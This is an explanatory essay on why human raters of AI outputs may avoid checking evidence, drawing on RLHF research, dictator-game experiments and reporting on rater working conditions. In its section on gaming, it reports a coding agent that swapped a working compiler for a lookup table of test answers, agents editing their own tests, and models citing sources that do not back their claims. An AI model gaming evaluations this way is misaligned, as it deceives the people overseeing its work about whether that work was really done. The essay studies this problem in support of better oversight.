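# Strategic ignorance among human evaluators of AI outputs

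## What can a rater of AI outputs choose not to know?

Strategic ignorance, also called willful ignorance, means declining available information because having it would make it harder to do what one prefers. The idea is old in criminal law, where courts have refused to excuse couriers who deliberately avoided asking what was in the package. Economists and psychologists later studied it in experiments. It matters for AI because developers use human judgments to train and test models, and raters can often look at more evidence than they do.

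It is hard to say whether raters sometimes avoid knowing on purpose. No published experiment seems to have offered them optional proof that a model was winning approval without doing the work, then counted how many declined to see it. The existing research includes measurements of models, surveys of the known weaknesses of human feedback, and some theory about dishonest voting, but none of it measures whether raters avoid information.

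### From a judgment to a trained model

The principal is the organisation, usually the AI developer, that commissions and uses judgments of a model's outputs. The rater is a person whom the principal pays or asks to make those judgments. Principal, rater and model are all involved in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the model to score well on that reward model.

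Suppose a prompt asks in which year a city's metro carried the most passengers, and the model produces two answers. Answer A gives 2017, with a passenger count and a link to the transport authority's annual report. Answer B offers the late 2010s as a guess, with a note that the model found no reliable count. The rater sees the two side by side and picks A. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic form of RLHF in which the rater provides only this choice, though some variants ask for a ranking or a score.

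The principal then fits a reward model, which scores outputs during training, to many thousands of such picks. The usual recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, treats each pick as a noisy sign of a difference in quality. If r is the score, then

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, and an output that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as likely as possible. After enough picks like the one above, an exact number with a link scores higher than a candid guess. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the model towards high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The trained model then gives exact numbers with links more often.

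Suppose, though, that the annual report contains no passenger count for 2017. The rater could have learned this by opening the link, but the dataset doesn't show whether she did. Casper and colleagues write the feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), a function of the human, the example and random noise, and they warn that this simple form misses a good deal. It has no term for what the rater decided to examine. There may also be no second rater to catch the error. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) points out that the pipeline treats raters' judgments as interchangeable, and so treats one per pair as enough.

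### Approval without the quality

Gaming here means model behaviour that raises ratings without improving the quality that the principal wants the ratings to measure. The term does not imply that the model intends this. Most researchers call this behaviour reward hacking.

The clearest coding case comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which set coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one suite of tests, each covering a single feature. A second, hidden suite combined the same features and added no new requirements, so a genuine solution should pass both. On the task of building a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looks up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the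 hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure dropped the genuine compiler because the table scored better on the visible tests, and a rater who relied on the test report would have made the same choice.

Such crude cheats were rare. More often, an agent built pieces that worked alone but failed together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate, and it could fairly be called unfinished work. It still fits the definition to the extent that a perfect test report wins approval for a database that fails about two in three combined queries. Automated tests, not people, scored these experiments, so the results show what a rater could be given but not what she would do with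 it.

The equivalent for factual answers is a confident claim whose cited source does not support it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers had 14 models write research reports and checked the citations. Among the leading commercial models, the links worked more than 94% of the time and led to a relevant page more than 80% of the time, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77% of cases.

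A language model made the judgments behind those last figures, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts. It failed claims whose support was merely uncertain, and it counted a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it. Both rules probably lower the score, so a claim that failed the check is not necessarily false. But *DeepTRACE* (2025), which used a different method to audit AI search engines and research agents, found citation accuracy of 40 to 80%, along with one-sided and highly confident answers to debate questions. The exact rate is uncertain and will differ for newer models, but it seems safe to say the problem was common. Neither study measured whether people rate the badly supported answers higher, so neither shows gaming in the strict sense.

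### What the rater could open, and at what price

*TestJack* (2026), on auditing coding benchmarks, and *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that makes cheating easy, together cover most of what a rater of code could examine. For factual answers, the list of things to examine comes from the three citation checks. The estimates of effort below are rough, and they depend on what the principal has built into the rating page.

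| Evidence | What it can reveal | What opening it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Features that fail in combination; a program fitted to the visible tests | Little to run, a lot to write |
| A slightly changed input | A branch that works only for the exact test input | One more run, and some idea of what to change |
| The code | Lookup tables, conditions keyed to test inputs | Hours for a large program, and the skill to read it |
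| Edits to the test files | An agent that altered its own tests | A glance, if the page displays them |
| The log of the agent's work | Reading the tests, then writing matching constants | Long reading, for suggestive evidence only |
| A second model's verdict | Plain cases of cheating | Seconds, if someone has already run it |
| The cited link | A missing page | One click |
| The cited page | A page on another subject | A skim |
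| The passage behind the claim | A source that does not support the answer | Close reading, repeated for every claim |

Quick checks of citations are nearly worthless. A rater who clicks the link will almost always find a page, and a skim will usually confirm that it is on topic. The failures that Onweller and colleagues found mostly show up only when a rater takes the time to check whether the source supports the claim, so a rater who stops at the quick checks is reassured without good reason. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues for tying each key claim to its specific evidence, partly to keep checking quick enough to do at scale.

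Code has a similar problem. The reference solutions in SpecBench average 19,500 lines, and the largest has about 110,000. Zhao and colleagues say that agents already write more code than any developer can review. They also found that the 90th percentile of the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests grows by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), but gaming still tends to be worst in the programs that take the most work to read.

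It isn't settled which evidence is most worth opening. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge caught unambiguous cheating very well and that hidden tests added little, whereas Zhao and colleagues' method relies entirely on hidden tests. The most likely explanation is the size of the programs. A judge can spot a hard-coded answer in a short solution to a programming problem, but a missing connection between two parts of a database shows only when something uses both. For unambiguous cheating, then, a principal could put a fairly reliable warning one click away from the rater, who could hardly say that she had no time to look at it.

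### Four reasons for an uninformed rating

A rater may judge without the evidence because it is unavailable, because she lacks the skill to read it, because reading it takes too much time or effort, or because she prefers not to have it. Only the last reason is strategic ignorance. The other three have been familiar for years, and Casper and colleagues give examples of each.

Raters sometimes lack the evidence they need. The survey describes raters who watched flat images of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to grasp an object. Training produced a hand that moved between the viewer and the object, which the raters could not tell from a grasp in two dimensions, and they had no other evidence to check. Raters can also lack skill. In one experiment that the survey cites, evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model,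 so extra time or pay would not have fixed those ratings.

Most people would first explain a rater's ignorance by the time and effort that checking takes. Principals often pay per judgment, and Casper and colleagues note that this rewards cutting corners. A rater who skips ten citations because checking them would halve her hourly earnings shows what economists call rational inattention. She declines the information only because she expects examining it to take more time or effort than it is worth.

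A rater reviewing the fake compiler might see a page showing that 97% of tests passed, with a button that would run the hidden suite at once. She suspects the hidden tests would fail. If they do, she must either write up a rejection or approve work she knows is bad. If she doesn't press the button, she can approve the work without much guilt. Effort no longer explains that choice, since pressing a button takes none, so she is avoiding the result.

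This suggests that making the evidence free and immediate would separate the two motives, because a rater who was saving effort would then look at it and a rater who was avoiding the news still wouldn't. In laboratory experiments on sharing money, some people turned down free information of this sort, but they were not rating AI outputs and usually stood to gain from not knowing. A rater paid by the task may not care whether the code compiles, in which case she has no preferred action to protect by not looking.

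The label looks the same in every case, and sometimes the rater made no choice about evidence. Wu asked 50 online participants to pick the better of two AI answers. On four trials each, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. Nobody had declined information; most had not noticed the swap, or had not said so. Nine participants who reported no swap at the time described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. A rater's silence is therefore weak evidence of what she knew, and would be even weaker evidence of why she didn't know it.

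### Misreporting is a different problem

Strategic ignorance is easy to confuse with strategic misreporting, in which a rater knows what she thinks but reports something else to sway the aggregate. Conitzer and colleagues give an example on a scale from 0 to 10. One rater thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If she reports 3, the average will be 5. If she reports 0, it will be 4, which is closer to her own view. Misreporting would not change the median, which is 6 in both cases.

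*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two recent RLHF methods designed for raters with differing preferences are also open to this kind of manipulation. For at least one of them, a single strategic rater can make the result arbitrarily worse in the worst case. The proof doesn't estimate how often raters try this.

Combining several ratings and rewarding honest reports don't correct for strategic ignorance. Suppose three raters all leave a citation unopened and each gives an 8 to an answer that deserves a 3. The mean and median are both 8. A rule that makes honest reporting each rater's best strategy doesn't help either, because all three already reported their true opinions and the rule doesn't affect how they formed them.

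### How the problem is posed now

Casper and colleagues sorted the weaknesses of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address, and fundamental ones, which call for something other than RLHF. Under the difficulty of oversight, they list raters who lack information, skill or time, and raters whom a model misleads. They don't list raters who would rather not know. This omission affects the sorting, because they class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable. Paying raters by the hour might well fix those mistakes, but it wouldn't help when a rater has the time and avoids the answer.

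The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since restated the problem in the research agenda of its Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* discusses human judgment under the heading of systematic human error. It considers a model that is more expert than its raters and whose outputs have a true quality that someone could in theory establish. It treats the task as mechanism design, which here means finding rules for collecting judgments that produce a good model even when the judges are flawed. Its open-ended list of flaws includes idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, faulty reasoning and "moral blind spots".

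The list does not include motivated avoidance. It could fit loosely under moral blind spots, but none of the sub-problems addresses it. The agenda's economics page, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, covers the strategic use of information, but there the AI chooses what to reveal and the human never declines to receive it. Of the three grants described in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, one applies information design to AI control and none concerns raters who avoid evidence.

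UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* does not list strategic ignorance among raters, but not much follows from that alone. The institute warns against inferring an area's importance from how much detail it gets, and it invites proposals on problems it has not listed. Two of its existing questions are closely related. It asks whether raters judge better when they can query the model, and whether they ask the most informative questions. It also asks whether raters ignore help from an AI assistant, which it attributes to overconfidence. A rater who ignores an assistant's warning may be overconfident, but she may also have preferred not to hear it, and an experiment that records only whether she followed the advice could not separate the two.

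## Why do people turn down free information?

Laboratory experiments in economics offer the best evidence that people sometimes refuse free information because they would rather not have it. The participants, mostly students and online workers, decided how much money they and a stranger would take home. These experiments can show that the motive exists and roughly how common it is when a little money is at stake, but not how often raters act on it.

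### Six dollars or five

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides what both players earn. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid each of them $5. Choosing B cost the dictator $1 and gave the recipient $4 more. When dictators could see both players' payoffs, 74% chose B.

In another version, dictators saw only their own payoffs. The recipient's payoffs came from one of two tables, and chance had already settled which.

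| | Dictator gets | Recipient gets, if interests conflict | Recipient gets, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The dictator knew both possibilities but not which one applied. She could find out for free by pressing a button on the screen, or she could choose without pressing it. Anyone who wanted to treat the recipient fairly had a good reason to press, since B was the kind choice in one case and hurt both players in the other. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of the experiments that followed, reports that 44% of dictators chose without looking. Where interests conflicted, the share choosing B fell to 37%, half of what it had been.

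Some of the dictators who skipped the button would probably have given up the extra dollar if they had known about the conflict. If they had all been people who would have taken the dollar anyway, the overall share of fair choices would have stayed near the baseline of 74%, and the dictators who looked would have been an unusually fair group. But 75% of those who looked and found a conflict chose B, almost the same as the baseline, while none of those who stayed ignorant in that situation did. The groups were small, and the closeness of the match is partly luck.

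Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly in the open version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. They use the term "moral wiggle room" for the freedom that uncertainty about consequences gives people to act selfishly without feeling or looking selfish. In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) argue that this account is too loose and redefine the term as any feature of a situation that makes a person's intentions hard to infer. Someone who didn't look may have been short of time, or may not have wanted to pry. On that definition, a rater who is paid by the task has plenty of wiggle room, because she can always say she was short of time.

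### Does the result hold up?

In the original design, looking took an extra click and a short wait. Not looking was an omission, and people tend to judge a harmful omission less severely than an equally harmful act. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed most of these differences between looking and not looking. Each dictator opened one of two folders, one labelled as revealing the recipient's payoffs and the other as not revealing them, so both choices took the same effort. The folders held envelopes of cash. Each dictator kept her own share and dropped the rest in a box, and the experimenters never learned who had chosen what.

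Even so, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. In the open version, 78% of dictators chose fairly, compared with 22% where interests conflicted and they could avoid knowing. Larson and Capra recruited only 54 students, half of them recipients, and the percentages fit seven people out of nine and two out of nine. Their reported p-value of 0.028 matches a one-sided test on those counts. A two-sided test would give about 0.057, so on its own the replication is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Unlike in the original, most dictators who looked and found a conflict took the $6 anyway, though that difference was not statistically significant.

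Later work shows that people do skip the information. Grossman and Hua found ignorance rates and sample sizes for 14 published articles that used this game. The rates ranged from 16% to 73%, and 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) chose without looking. Researchers have also reported null results in Norwegian samples, donation settings and trust games, and Grossman and Hua say no consistent explanation exists for them. Small changes in wording have had large effects in pilot studies. There is no natural rate of willful ignorance that would apply across settings.

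*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), the largest synthesis, is a meta-analysis of 56 treatment effects, drawn from 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in the original game and variations on it. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily obtainable information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when experimenters provided it.

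The fall of 15.6 points helps to separate people who need ignorance to be selfish from people who would be selfish anyway. Someone who would take the extra money whatever she knew counts towards the 40% if she skips the button, but she adds nothing to the fall because she makes the same choice in both conditions. Suppose nearly everyone who stays ignorant takes the selfish option, as in the two experiments above. Then about two in five avoiders (15.6 out of 40) would have been generous if informed, and the other three would have been selfish regardless. This division is rough, because the two averages pool studies with different designs and some people choose generously without looking.

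Vu and colleagues consider their evidence consistent with people seeking an excuse that lets them keep a positive view of themselves. But the data would look the same if participants were distracted and picked the larger payoff without reading further, but would have shared if shown the facts. The fall in altruism shows that ignorance changed what people did, not that they stayed ignorant to have an excuse.

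### What not knowing protects

Ignorance can give a person an excuse in her own eyes, even when she knows that she chose it. *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) explains this with a model in which a person cares about her self-image and treats her own behaviour as evidence of what she is like. A choice made in ignorance is weaker evidence than one made after learning the facts, so she can still think that she would have done the right thing if she had known.

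Research in this field commonly starts from the idea that people have to infer their own character. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, trace this idea to the psychological theory that people can't observe their own motives directly and work them out from how they act. They write the simplest version of the benefit a person gets from her self-image as s·f(I), where I is what she ends up believing about herself, f increases as that belief improves, and s measures how much the belief matters to her at the time.

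A made-up population shows why someone who would share if she knew the facts might still prefer not to know them. Of 100 dictators, 25 don't care about the recipient, 50 care a little and 25 care a lot. Suppose that the certainty of being a caring person is worth 90 cents to each of them, and a two-thirds belief in it is worth 60 cents. Those who care a little also get 20 cents' worth of satisfaction when the recipient ends up with $5. One of them faces these values:

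- If she looks and finds a conflict, sharing is worth $5 + $0.20 + $0.90 = $6.10. Taking the $6 is worth $6.00, because only a person who didn't care would do it knowingly. She shares.
- If she looks and finds that interests agree, option A is worth $6 + $0.20 + $0.90 = $7.10. Looking is therefore worth $6.60 on average.
- If she doesn't look and takes A, she gets $6, plus 10 cents for the even chance that the recipient gained, plus 60 cents of self-image, or $6.70.

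She prefers not to look, by 10 cents. She gets the 60 cents because of who else skips the button. In this population, the 25 who don't care also skip it and the 25 who care a lot press it, so two out of three people who skip it care somewhat. If only the uncaring skipped it, skipping would look as bad as knowingly taking the money, and the excuse would be worthless. The example also shows that people who care somewhat are the most likely to use the excuse, because what they know can change what they choose. People who care a lot will look, and people who don't care at all lose little by being found out.

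*Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2013), an earlier version of the work, reports two experiments that fit this account well. Many participants who wouldn't reveal the other person's payoff before deciding did reveal it afterwards, when it could no longer affect their choice. Some even paid to stay ignorant. Laziness explains neither result, since revealing the payoff took no more effort before the decision than after it, and a person wouldn't pay just to avoid a click.

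It is less clear that these people were protecting their self-image. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues treat the fear of looking bad to others, a change in what seems socially acceptable, and the guilt a person expects to feel as separate mechanisms that need separate tests. Larson and Capra's anonymous envelopes make fear of other people's opinions an unlikely explanation in their experiment, but do not rule out guilt. Bénabou and Henkel stress that a concern with self-image can operate in private. Unlike worry about what others think, it could therefore affect a rater whose clicks nobody records.

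### Taking the selfish motive away

All of this assumes that people who skip the button have a motive for skipping it. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested that assumption in six studies with 6,421 participants, and their results cast serious doubt on it.

Earlier researchers often estimated the role of image by taking the share of people who avoided information and subtracting the share who acted selfishly when fully informed. They assumed that selfish people have no use for the information, so everyone left over must be looking for an excuse. Exley and Kessler give two reasons why this method goes wrong. The estimate may be too low because some selfish people also avoid information to feel better about their choice, or too high because some generous people skip it out of laziness, inattention or confusion and then enjoy the extra money.

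Their alternative is a control condition. Some participants played the usual game, in most of the studies at a tenth of the original stakes. There they chose between 60 cents for themselves with either 10 or 50 for a stranger, and 50 cents for themselves with either 50 or 10 for the stranger. Other participants made the same decision with the same button, but their own share went to a third person. In that condition a participant can't be selfish, because neither option pays her anything. If she wants to think well of herself, she should look and then choose what seems right. Any avoidance in this condition must have some cause other than protecting her image.

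The percentages below come from a draft with the same title, Exley and Kessler (2021), which covers four of the studies and 4,626 participants. Participants in the first three studies were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Those in the fourth were undergraduates, who played for the original dollar amounts.

| Study | Avoided, own money at stake | Avoided, only others' money at stake | Share of avoidance due to image |
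|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 55% | 19% |
| 2 | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| 3 | 65% | 52% | 22% |
| 4 | 62% | 41% | 34% |

The small mismatches are due to rounding. In every study, more people avoided the information when it threatened their own earnings, so some people avoid it to protect their image. But between 66% and 81% of the avoidance has other causes. For the first three studies, the old subtraction would have put the image share at 51 to 56%, more than twice as high. In a later version of the paper, Exley and Kessler report that the conclusion also holds with higher stakes online and with a different control condition.

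The individual estimates are imprecise. In the first study, the gap was 13 percentage points with a standard error of 5, so a gap of about 3 to 23 points would fit the data, and the higher figure for students could be chance. People may also pay less attention when their own money isn't involved, which would raise avoidance in the control and hide some of the image motive. Exley and Kessler checked this with payoffs that gave the first player 50 cents whatever happened, so no choice could be selfish. Whether that player was the participant or a stranger made no difference to avoidance. They therefore treat their shares as upper limits.

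With the same payoffs, participants chose between an option that gave another person 50 cents and one that gave 10. They had nothing to lose by helping, and the players' interests did not conflict. When the experimenters told them which option was which, 92% chose the one that helped. When they had to press a button to find out, 43 to 47% chose without pressing it, although they had passed a comprehension check and were willing to help. Avoidance fell to 20 to 25% when participants had to accept or decline the information before doing anything else, which points towards inattention, confusion or laziness.

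Some of the remaining avoidance has a different motive. When only other people's money was involved, avoidance was 7 to 12 points higher if the players' interests could conflict than if they couldn't. Exley and Kessler suggest that some people dislike having to favour one stranger over another, or don't want to learn that the outcome they hoped for is out of reach. Similarly, a rater who likes an answer might not run the tests because she would hate to have to fail it. That would be strategic ignorance, even though she isn't protecting her image. In the studies that measured both, these points and the image gap together account for only about a third to two-fifths of the avoidance.

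### How much of the 40% is strategic?

The 40% in the meta-analysis counts everyone who chose without looking, whatever the reason. If image concerns explain the same proportion of it as in Exley and Kessler's first four studies, about 8 to 14% of participants avoid information to protect their image. That may be too low. Avoidance in those studies was well above the meta-analytic average, perhaps because the online setting or the screen design produced more careless choices. If so, the gap in percentage points, which was 13 to 21, is the better guide. A fair estimate seems to be between one person in twelve and one in five, at least when the choice involves small sums of money and strangers.

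The 15.6-point fall in altruism still holds after this correction because it compares what people did, whatever their reasons. Avoiders who would have shared if informed still didn't share. The consequence is similar for a principal, since a careless rater and an evasive one can both approve a program that fails its hidden tests. But the game shows that most people who skip a free button may be careless.

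### From the dictator game to the rating job

The most important difference between dictators and raters is pay. A dictator who stays ignorant can keep an extra dollar with a clear conscience, but a rater who earns the same for approving as for rejecting gains nothing by choosing one over the other. She is more like the participants in Exley and Kessler's control condition, 41 to 55% of whom didn't look at the information even though they had no selfishness to excuse. If she has to write up rejections but not approvals, she does have a selfish reason to stay ignorant, because approving saves time, which lets her earn more if she is paid by the task.

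The victims also differ. In the game, one stranger loses $4 because of one decision. A careless approval harms the principal, whose model gets slightly worse, and users the rater will never meet. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information more when the selfish option is unlikely to hurt anyone, because ignorance then causes less guilt. But harm this remote may not trouble a rater even when she knows about it, in which case she doesn't need ignorance as an excuse.

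The rater's conduct may be easier to see than the harm it does. Larson and Capra's recipients got an envelope of cash and couldn't tell whether the dictator had looked, which may have given the dictators more room to be selfish. A principal, by contrast, can log every link that a rater opens. The rater has also accepted a job that consists of judging, whereas nobody asked the dictators to inform themselves. Both facts should make ignorance a poorer excuse for raters than for dictators, although none of these experiments tested this.

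Finally, the rater faces the choice repeatedly. Participants in the meta-analysis averaged about five decisions each, and a rater might make that many before her first break. If Grossman and van der Weele are right, the excuse should become less convincing each time she uses it, since a person can blame haste for one unopened test report but not easily for 500. She also learns what the evidence tends to contain, whereas a dictator who plays once knows only that the chance of a conflict is even. If a rater opens 20 citations, finds them all sound and stops checking, she is saving time on a reasonable guess. It is much harder to believe that she is only saving time if she stops after finding that six of the 20 don't support the answer.

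## When is a rater better off not looking?

A rater may skip a check to save time or to avoid an unwelcome result. A small decision model can show what each motive is worth to her and when the second one arises. The dollar amounts in the model are illustrative. Evidence on how realistic they are comes from reporting on raters' work, experiments with auditors, and an experiment in which people predicted an AI's choices. None of this evidence comes from observing raters decide whether to look, so what follows is mostly theory.

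### What a look has to earn

A rater sees an answer that seems good. She can approve it immediately or first open the evidence, which takes time worth c = 50 cents to her. The answer is a case of gaming with probability g = 0.10, and if it is, the evidence reveals it with probability d = 0.8. If she then flags the answer and the principal confirms the problem, she gets a bonus b.

Only 8% of looks end in a catch (0.10 × 0.8), so she looks if

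g·d·b > c

With these numbers, b has to be more than $6.25, which is 12.5 times the cost of one look, because each catch also has to cover the cost of the looks that find nothing.

Flagging may also cost her money. Suppose the principal compares each flag with a second rater's verdict and deducts $2 if they disagree. If agreement is scored automatically, she could lose the $2 even if the principal later confirms the flag. There is a 70% chance that the second rater approved the answer without looking, so a flag costs her L = $1.40 on average. She now looks if g·d·(b − L) > c, so the bonus has to be more than $7.65.

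The 70% depends on what other raters do. If nobody else looks, the second rater approves everything the first one flags, L is $2, and the bonus has to exceed $8.25. If everybody else looks, the second rater misses only a fifth of the gaming, L falls to 40 cents, and the bonus only has to exceed $6.65. A bonus of $7.50 falls between these thresholds, so raters would look only if enough others already did.

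All of this is rational inattention. The rater does not mind learning the result, and if looking took no time, she would look whenever the bonus was above $1.40.

### The cost of knowing

If there is no bonus and the evidence is free, looking still can't hurt her, because she can find the problem and approve the answer anyway, as she would have without looking. By a general result in decision theory, a person who can ignore information never expects to lose by having it.

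She does lose if approving a bad answer knowingly costs her something that approving it in ignorance doesn't. Call this extra cost k. It might be a matter of conscience, as in Grossman and van der Weele's model of self-image, or the principal might hold her to account for what she knew. Once she has found a problem, she takes the cheaper of two bad options, which are to flag it and lose L or to approve it and lose k. Her expected loss from knowing is

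g·d·min(L, k)

If k is $1, she approves, and the loss averages 8 cents an answer. If k is $3, she flags instead, and the loss averages 11 cents. So even a rater who would report every problem she found could be better off not finding any.

Nobody seems to have measured k for raters. Most of the informed players in Dana, Weber and Kuang's dictator game gave up a dollar to be fair, so a k of $1 is plausible for them. But they did so partly to benefit the stranger, and the people whom a bad rating harms are harder to picture.

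The principal can also raise k by accident. Suppose it logs which evidence each rater opens and disciplines those who approved an answer after seeing a failed test. The rule penalises only raters who looked, so it gives raters another reason not to look.

Eight cents is a weak motive, since a rater paid $30 an hour earns it in under ten seconds. If the evidence is a long program, the effort of reading it will affect the rater's choice far more than any wish not to know. If it is a test result one click away, 8 cents could decide whether the rater looks, but so could a little curiosity or pride in doing the job properly.

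When gaming is more common, a rater who is saving time has more reason to look, because each look is more likely to earn the bonus. But a rater who is avoiding the news has less reason to look if there is no bonus, because she expects to lose more by knowing. Her expected loss would be 40 cents instead of 8 if half of all answers involved gaming. Stopping after six bad citations in 20 therefore looks more suspicious than stopping after none.

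### What a minute costs

An average rater earns fifty cents in about one minute. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that AI trainers earn an average of $31 an hour, and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, compiled the figures from job sites. It has some interest in making its own average of $111 look generous.

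The spread around that average is wide. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors who evaluate AI answers, and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. At those rates, a two-minute check costs the doctor $6 and the Filipino worker 25 cents. In the model, the bonus would have to exceed $76.40 to persuade the doctor to check, and $4.53 to persuade the Filipino worker. The raters who can best read difficult evidence therefore need the largest bonuses.

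That assumes the rater bears the cost of her own time. If she earns an hourly wage and nobody limits how long she takes, checking costs her nothing and the principal pays for it. Time limits change this. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert identified as Victoria says that soon after she started working for a leading AI developer through a recruitment platform, the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. A check that fits within such a limit costs her almost nothing, but one that doesn't can cost her the whole fee. If the fee is $4, the bonus has to exceed $51.40.

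Victoria also ran short of work. The project tripled its workforce, other raters took new tasks within seconds, and her paid time fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks. Her idle time didn't help her check answers, because she couldn't use it once a task's time limit had passed, and while she checked one answer, someone else might take the next task.

Her account fits a wider pattern. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and Infobae reports that almost all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta until the project ended, and days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) drew on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews, and concluded that the poor conditions seen in poorer countries are also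 widespread in the United States. Unpaid time adds to the pressure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South spent 22.7 hours a week on their platform, 7.8 of them without pay.

Raters sometimes face these limits even when the principal knows that the answers are unreliable. In its 2023 instructions, Google warned raters of its chatbot Bard that answers often misrepresented the evidence or added things that weren't in it. Yet Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some workers had as little as three minutes for a task. Checking the sources for two minutes would have used most of that time.

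Workers who talk to journalists and unions are probably unhappier than average. Dagens PS also mentions a doctor who says that Mercor pays him as much per hour as medicine does. Together, the reports make it fairly certain that some raters work under limits that penalize checking, but it's unclear from them how many do.

### What a flag costs

There is less evidence for the $1.40. Comparing two answers often has no single right result, so a principal can't just mark the rater's choice as correct or incorrect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ways around this, including checks by experts, which it treats as the current industry standard, and methods that measure agreement among raters or tie pay to it. It doesn't estimate how many principals deduct money for disagreement, or how much they deduct.

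Liu and colleagues propose checking whether a rater is consistent with herself. This works well on the careless rater in their model, who picks an answer at random. It would be less useful against someone who always approves the more polished answer and never opens the evidence, because she would be perfectly consistent. Their model also assumes that effort makes a rater worse off but knowledge never does, so it covers rational inattention and leaves out strategic ignorance.

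Many raters may be more afraid of losing their jobs. Bianet reports that workers on Victoria's project worried openly that one poorly rated task could end their contracts. Outlier's terms allow it to withhold pay during an investigation and to close an account without notice for any reason, according to Infobae. One worker quoted by Dagens PS lost $3,000 in unpaid work when a platform closed their account after accusing them of cheating, which the worker denied. If an unpopular flag carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of such a loss, L would rise by $3 and the bonus would have to exceed $10.65.

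The bonus is even harder to determine. Some experts in effect have one built into the job, because they write problems that the model should get wrong and then correct its answer, so finding a fault completes the task. A rater who compares two finished answers for a flat fee gets nothing extra for finding a fault. Her b is close to zero, so any downside to knowing matters most for her.

### Marked down for finding nothing

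So far, a rater who looks and finds nothing has lost only time. Evidence from auditing suggests that looking can also hurt her reputation. Auditors check company accounts for misstatements, and their profession asks them to follow up anything suspicious. Many of these searches end in an innocent explanation. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested whether supervisors judge such searches fairly.

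In the original study, 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, evaluated a fictional junior called Sam. Sam notices that a division's revenue has grown by 7% while its workforce and production space have each shrunk by about 20%. He investigates and goes over budget. Half of the seniors read that he found a misstatement, and the other half read that the division had moved some operations overseas and the accounts were correct. Sam saw the same warning signs and did the same work in both versions. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in a replication with the same main title, used nearly the same case with 89 seniors from two of the eight largest international accounting firms.

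The scale ran from −5 to +5, with 0 meaning Sam had met expectations. In the version of the original study closest to the replication, he scored 3.18 if he found a misstatement and 1.69 if he didn't. In the replication, he scored 3.26 and 1.65, a gap of about one standard deviation. Seniors who read that he had found nothing were more likely to see his extra hours as lost time. Neither closer consultation with the supervisor nor stronger support from the client's audit committee had removed the gap in 2016. A note in the budget file explaining why Sam had investigated didn't remove it either.

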